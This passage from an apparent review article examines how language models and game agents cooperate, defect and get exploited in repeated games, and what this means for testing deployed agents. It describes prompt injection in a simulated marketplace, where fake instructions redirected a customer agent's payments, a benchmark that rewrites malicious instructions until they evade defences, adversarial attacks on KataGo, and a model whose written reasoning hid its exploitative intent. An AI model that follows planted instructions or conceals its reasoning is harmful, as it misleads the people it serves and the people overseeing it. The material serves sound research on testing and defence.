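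When the models didn't know the match length, 52 of 80 matches (65 per cent) ended in an attack, compared with all 80 when they did. Most of the difference came from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in its 20 matches of unknown length, while all 20 of its matches of known length ended in an attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini had little room to become more aggressive, because 52 of their 60 matches of unknown length already ended in an attack.

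Most attacks came in the first round, even when the models were told there would be ten. Backward induction predicts this, and 27 per cent of the models' explanations reasoned backwards from the last round when the length was known, compared with 1 per cent when it was unknown.

The unknown length was GPT-5's justification for attacking immediately, to avoid the worst outcome, and Sonnet's reason to try cooperating. Without points, neither could calculate how many peaceful rounds would make up for not attacking, so the experiment can't show which of them judged the unknown length better.

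Smaller models may not reason backwards at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a public goods game. Each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each player gets back 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so a contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

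Only the 32-billion-parameter version tuned to follow instructions contributed more when the prompt gave a continuation probability instead of a fixed length. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its output. At all but one of the randomness settings, even this version kept contributing its usual amount in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

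In a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which Teo cites, 25 models did start defecting in the last round of fixed-length games. Teo suggests that backward induction may require larger models than those in the Qwen experiment. Knowing when the game ends therefore undermines cooperation in larger models from several companies. The failure to defect in the last round has so far been found only in small models from one family.

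### Mistakes in prompts and records

Researchers can also misjudge what a model knew. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* judged the cooperation of seven models by the prediction for players who know which round is last. The audit also found a recording error that could be mistaken for defection near the end of a match. Each answer was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before it gave a move. The program recorded these empty answers as defections, and they made up 78 per cent of Kimi's moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The first version had credited Kimi with strategic timing. In the faulty records, cooperation across all seven models fell to 76 per cent. Without the empty answers, it was about 94 per cent in the first two rounds and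 still about 90 per cent in rounds 11 to 15.

The remaining cooperation may be partly due to the messages the models could exchange before each move. In Chupilkin's game, when the match length was unknown, public messages reduced the share of matches that ended in an attack from 65 to 42.5 per cent.

The wording of a prompt can affect how a model plays as much as the information in it. In a bluffing game from the same audit, GPT-4o mini bluffed on 8 per cent of its low numbers with the original prompt and on 65 to 67 per cent with two rewordings of the same rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 58 per cent of the time with all three prompts. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model plays in general.

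### One small model against five opponents

Cooperation rates don't show whether a model has recognised its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines this recognition in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 matches with Axelrod's payoffs, 50 against each of the five strategies introduced at the start.

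Every match lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt left this out. It gave a 70 per cent chance of another round and showed only the ten most recent rounds. At those odds, only about one match in 31,000 would reach 30 rounds.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it which of the five opponents it was facing and what it would do next. The table compares its answers before any reasoning with its answers after the last sentence. The best move depends on the opponent's real strategy. For example, the best move against a grim trigger that the model has already provoked is to defect.

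| Opponent | Right opponent, before | Right opponent, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random play | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model defected more often against the opponent that always cooperates as it became more certain of that opponent's strategy. Its average probability of defecting rose from 60 per cent in the first ten rounds to 98 per cent in the last ten. In one match, it cooperated seven times and then defected in all 23 remaining rounds.

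After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, a player can't tell this opponent from grim trigger, but the first defection may still have been sensible. At a continuation probability of 0.7, the expected number of further rounds is about 2.3. By the earlier formula, defecting at that point raises the expected score if the opponent is more than 29 per cent likely to be an unconditional cooperator rather than grim trigger.

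The model's score against grim trigger makes its play look better than it was. Its probability of defecting averaged 63 per cent in the first ten rounds, so it usually ended cooperation early, and from then on defecting counted as the best move.

Tit-for-tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model's moves worse. The model defected, tit-for-tat copied it, and as mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misclassified tit-for-tat as a constant defector. The model's probability of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten.

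With the stated odds, this mistake loses a player many points against tit-for-tat. After a mutual defection, a player who returns to cooperating earns 7 points on average over the rest of the match, compared with 3.3 for one who keeps defecting. The player can test for tit-for-tat by cooperating in one round and defecting in the next, then returning to cooperation if the opponent cooperated in that second round. The test is worthwhile if the opponent is more than about 22 per cent likely to be tit-for-tat rather than a constant defector.

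In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one round, the probability it gave to tit-for-tat was close to 1 from about sentence 50 to sentence 67 of the reasoning. The model then reconsidered one of its own earlier defections, and by sentence 75 the probability had fallen to almost zero.

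Two features of the experiment make the 94.6 per cent harder to interpret. The model already named tit-for-tat in about half of these rounds before it had reasoned, so some of the earlier right answers may have been default guesses. Also, after ten mutual defections, the model had no evidence in the visible record to distinguish tit-for-tat from a constant defector or a provoked grim trigger.

Reasoning also made the model more likely to defect in general. Its probability of defecting rose by 36 percentage points against tit-for-tat and by 55 to 59 points against the three opponents that ignore its moves. Defection is the best response to all three, so part of the improvement in the table may come from this general shift. This is clearest against random play, where the model chose the best move with a probability of 87 per cent but identified the opponent only 26 per cent of the time.

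The model's written reasoning didn't record everything that influenced it. When the researchers decoded words from its internal activity in one tit-for-tat round, terms related to exploitation appeared 605 tokens before the model first wrote "exploit". Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave open whether much larger models make the same mistakes. They tested only opponents with fixed strategies, so the results don't show how the model would respond to one that was learning about it.

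### Adapting to opponents in other experiments

Larger models can also fail to adapt to a simple rule. Zheng and colleagues had their six models play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of two programs, with prompts that mentioned only "multiple trials". Each program followed its rule 80 per cent of the time. The first program's rule was to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, to switch to the move that beats its last one. The second program's rule was to repeat its move after a loss and, after a win, to switch to the move that its last one beats.

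On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than they lost against the first program but lost 6.4 more than they won against the second. People beat both programs. DeepSeek-R1 did worst against the second program despite its stronger reasoning, with 20 more losses than wins.

In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, one of the most successful players was a short program that used Bayes' rule. It considered only four possible opponent strategies (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect) and played the best response to the most likely one. In the tournament with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at a continuation probability of 0.9, it grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini grew to three and Gemini stayed at two. The setting favoured the program, because the other players were mostly simple rules and two of them, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, were among the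 four strategies it considered.

The last tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and removed all the fixed strategies except the Bayesian program and random play. The models differed most in how they responded after they cooperated and the opponent defected. Claude cooperated again in the next round 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 per cent. Gemini and the Bayesian program tied for first place, with Claude just behind.

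The broadest evidence on newer models comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who tested six models in four games where cooperation benefits the group but each player gains by defecting. They scored payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 in repeated matches with the same partners, where each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Cooperation in repeated play is therefore not limited to small or older models, although scores varied widely between games and opponents.

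Changing partners after every round reduced the average to 0.32, even though each player could see a new partner's last three rounds. When players could also see how those earlier partners had behaved, the average fell to 0.23. In theory, this information can help players distinguish a defector from someone who was punishing one. But the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

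None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026, and Tewolde and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low reasoning setting. They also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. In matches with the same partners, the average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 because models that cooperated successfully with one another became more common. Payne and Alloui-Cros applied similar selection at a continuation probability of 0.25, which made defection more common.

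## What this means for the safety of AI agents

Companies already offer agents that shop for consumers and agents that answer customers for businesses. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, point out that designers have so far assumed that each agent would deal with a person, although the two kinds of agent could soon deal with each other. A company chooses such an agent's policy once, and thousands of copies may then use it with opponents the company knows nothing about. Most of the evidence on how this could go wrong comes from games with a small table of payoffs, but Go programs and simulated markets provide some from richer settings.

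### A policy of giving in invites demands

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a game in which a threatener demands something from a target. The target's payoff comes first:

| | Threatener makes the threat | Threatener does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
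| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Once the threatener has committed, giving in saves the target 5 points. But if the target gives in with probability q, the threat is worth 5q − 2(1 − q) to the threatener, which is positive only if q is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If the target gives in less often, the threatener has no reason to make the threat. This assumes that threateners know or can learn the target's policy, and that they make threats only when they expect to gain.

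Tests of LAFF in matrix games support the argument, since bullying earned far less against an algorithm that didn't reward it. The simulated market of Bansal and colleagues offers more realistic but less direct evidence. Language models search for a restaurant or contractor on a customer's behalf, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. The researchers gave some businesses descriptions with invented awards, false reviews or fake instructions to the customer's agent. The fake instructions often redirected all payments to the manipulative business when the customer's agent was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Manipulation was therefore profitable against only some models. However, the businesses couldn't choose their tactics in response, so the experiment doesn't show that weak agents attract more manipulation.

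Refusing to give in loses points when opponents carry out threats they would have made anyway. Suppose a share f of opponents threaten whatever the target's policy is, and the rest threaten only when they expect to gain from it. A target that always gives in loses 5 points to every opponent, while one that always refuses loses 10 points to each opponent in the share f and nothing to the others, so refusing is better only if f is below one half.

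A hidden length can also help the threatener. If both sides know which round is last, the threatener would lose 2 points and gain nothing by carrying out a threat in that round, so the threat isn't credible, and by backward induction neither are the earlier ones. If the end is hidden, a threatener can carry out one threat to make the next more believable. This is worthwhile if the target then gives in for good and the expected number of further rounds is above 0.4, which requires a continuation probability above 2/7. A target that refuses once loses 5 extra points. Even if the threats then stop, it needs an average of at least one further round to recover them, which requires a continuation probability of at least 1/2. Below that, refusing makes sense only if it also influences other opponents.

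The most serious objection is that both sides can reason this way. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does, and both carry out their threats. Letting agents inspect each other may help them notice dangerous commitments, but it also makes commitments more useful, because a commitment helps only if the other side knows about it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, likewise notes that agents can use the ability to commit either to make threats or to resist them. It suggests limiting agents' power to commit and keeping people involved.

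Clifton also discusses a way to make failed threats less harmful. The target adopts a surrogate goal, something it doesn't value but treats as if it did, and arranges for the threatener to lose slightly less from a failed threat against this goal than from one against its real goals. In Clifton's example, the threatener loses 1.9 points instead of 2. The threatener therefore prefers to threaten the surrogate, and if the target refuses, it loses nothing it cares about. This works only if the threatener believes the target holds the surrogate goal, and it is unclear how a target could make that believable.

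### Attackers can practise on other copies

Hiding the last round makes an exploit that needs long preparation unprofitable within one match, but it gives much less protection to a policy that many copies share. At a continuation probability of 0.99, only about one match in 23,000 lasts 1,000 rounds. But an attacker who needs 1,000 rounds to find a weakness can collect them over ten matches of average length. If the attacker loses 1 point per round while practicing and then gains 1 point per round by using the weakness, they break even after another ten matches and profit from every later copy.

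Attacks on Go programs show how effective such practice can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's internal settings. Training the attacker to beat KataGo took less than 14 per cent of the computing power that KataGo had used to learn by playing itself.

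The attacker's first trick was to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. After the researchers blocked the trick, a new attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. Amateurs could beat this attacker, but it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

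Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had added positions from known attacks to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns to improve, and built a new program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. "Visits" measures how much the program searched before each move.

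| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's additional training stopped the original attack completely, and the program that had been through nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to attackers it had played before. Searching longer also helped. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536. But defending against a known attack was much easier than preventing a new one. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of the defended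 program's computing power.

Attacks on language-model agents follow a similar pattern. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that rewrites malicious instructions until they get past whatever defence the agent uses. The most robust defences restricted the sources an agent could use for its actions' inputs, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

The attacker in the Go experiments had two advantages that a stranger dealing with a deployed agent may not have. The Go program never changed, and the attacker could query it without limit. The owner of a deployed agent can limit access, watch for repeated probing and update the agent, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while an attacker is still learning. Limiting access may still not be enough, because the attack on KataGo also worked against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to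 carry it out themselves.

Even after practice, an attacker that profits from a false history has to build it again with each new copy of the agent, unless the copies share what they learn. So a hidden match length still gives some protection against this kind of deception, even if the attacker already knows the agent's algorithm.

### Firm agents can fight over what is fair

An agent that punishes exploitation needs a standard for recognising it. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how two agents with reasonable but different standards can end up in conflict. Their simplest example is a game in which the players have to choose the same option:

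| | Other chooses B | Other chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Someone who wants the highest total payoff prefers B, which gives 5 points, while someone who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible prefers S. Tossing a coin to choose between B and S gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two players' average payoffs, another common standard. If the row player insists on B and the column player on S, both get nothing.

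Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately, using LOLA and a learned form of tit-for-tat, then paired them. In the prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation, the agents usually cooperated. In the game above, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both favoured the same standard, and much worse if they favoured different ones. The researchers found the same pattern in a small grid world where two agents collect coins. There, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook the other agent's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

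The proposed remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable standards. If the opponent seems to follow another standard on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that no standard on the list can explain. In the game above, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common. If both agents draw from the same two standards and notice a mismatch at once, they waste one round on average, which is tolerable even when the match might be short. Grim trigger, which punishes permanently, could make them waste the rest of the match, and Clifton calls it "an extremely dangerous strategy for promoting cooperation".

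But flexibility has a price, which is the best argument for staying firm. An agent that accepts either B or S will end up with S against an opponent that accepts only S. Suppose two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome. The row player then gets:

| Row player's policy | Against a flexible opponent | Against one that insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| Insist on B | 4 | 0 |
| Accept either | 3 | 2 |

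Insisting on B is better only if more than two thirds of opponents are flexible. The same threshold applies to a column player deciding whether to insist on S. Firmness therefore works best when few agents are firm, and a developer who expects other developers to build firm agents has a reason to build a flexible one.

An agent with a limited list of acceptable standards can refuse unreasonable demands and still accept several reasonable ones. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two possible agreements, one giving the players 15 and 10 and the other giving them 1 and 11. No standard that treats the players alike would choose the second, since it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. The agent can therefore refuse a demand for it. The opponent can still claim whichever standard on the list suits it best, but it can't demand more than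 that standard allows.

It is unclear how well this would work between strangers. The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, and without that knowledge an agent can't easily tell whether another is applying a different standard or making a selfish demand. Hammond and colleagues describe a richer setting, a simulation called GovSim, in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the best models avoided collapse in only 54 per cent of runs. This doesn't settle the question, because the agents may have disagreed about fair shares, but they may also have been greedy or planned badly.

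### Short tests may miss long-term behaviour

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Tests that include other agents often consist of a single encounter or have an announced number of rounds. Their results may not predict how an agent behaves in open-ended interactions, because its best policy depends on what it expects to happen later. In Chupilkin's experiment, for example, whether Claude Sonnet attacked depended entirely on whether it knew the match length, so a tester who used only one of the two prompts would have wrongly predicted its behavior under the other.

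In the simulated market, every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But the market was static, and neither it nor the agents adapted to earlier transactions. In a lasting market, businesses would probably notice the habit and compete on speed instead of quality, and they might also raise their prices. The researchers set the value of a suitable order at twice its average price, so a fast business could charge nearly double that average if the customer's agent accepted any worthwhile first offer. But repeated dealings might also help the customer, whose agent could learn to wait for other offers or to avoid a business that had overcharged.

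Short tests use few resources and are easy to interpret. They can also be enough for some policies that behave the same at any match length, such as reacting only to the last move. But testers can't tell from a short test whether an agent has such a policy or will change its behaviour later. A longer test can't rule out a change after the test ends either. At best, testing several lengths shows whether behaviour is already changing with length, and in which direction.

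### What a better test would vary

A more informative test would change four things separately:

| What changes | Possible settings | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuation probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.99 | Whether the agent cooperates only when the future is worth enough |
| Information about the length | The exact number, the odds, the bounds, or nothing | Whether the agent responds to the wording or to the actual odds |
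| Opponent pool | Cooperators, bullies, followers, copies of the agent, and agents with other standards of fairness | Whether the agent yields too easily or punishes reasonable partners |
| Opponents' practice | None, 100 matches or 10,000 matches against the agent | How much effort it takes to find a weakness |

Testers should use the same set of actual match lengths for every wording of the prompt, so they can tell whether the wording or the length caused a difference in the results. They should also record exactly what each prompt revealed about the end of the match, since this has been misjudged in at least one benchmark.

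The settings may also interact. In the simulated market, showing a customer's agent 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, but by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A ranking of models from one version of the market might therefore be wrong for another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) discusses two methods that could help testers find such cases. MAESTRO chooses the environment and the opponent together, because some weaknesses appear only in certain combinations. MADRID does not need to train an opponent before it searches for situations in which an agent fails.

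The Go studies suggest a way to test an agent against opponents that adapt. The tester freezes a copy of the agent, lets an attacker practise against it with a fixed budget, and then starts new matches of hidden length. Repeating the test with larger budgets shows how much practice an attacker needs before it gains from exploiting the agent. If developers add a defence, the tester has to train a new attacker against the defended version, because a defence that stops the old attacker may not stop a new one. This can take a lot of computing power. In the nine-round Go defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

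The test should also measure how well opponents score. An agent may score well on average and still reward bullying. To detect this, the tester can let opponents change their policies between matches based on which ones have scored best. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes a related approach for agents that help people find information. The approach tracks users' choices and each agent's market share over many interactions, instead of scoring each answer separately.

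Even a test with all these features would be a simulation. Bansal and colleagues used invented customers and businesses, and real ones may have more to lose, know more about each other or have legal remedies if they are cheated. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for studies that compare the results of such tests with what agents do after deployment.
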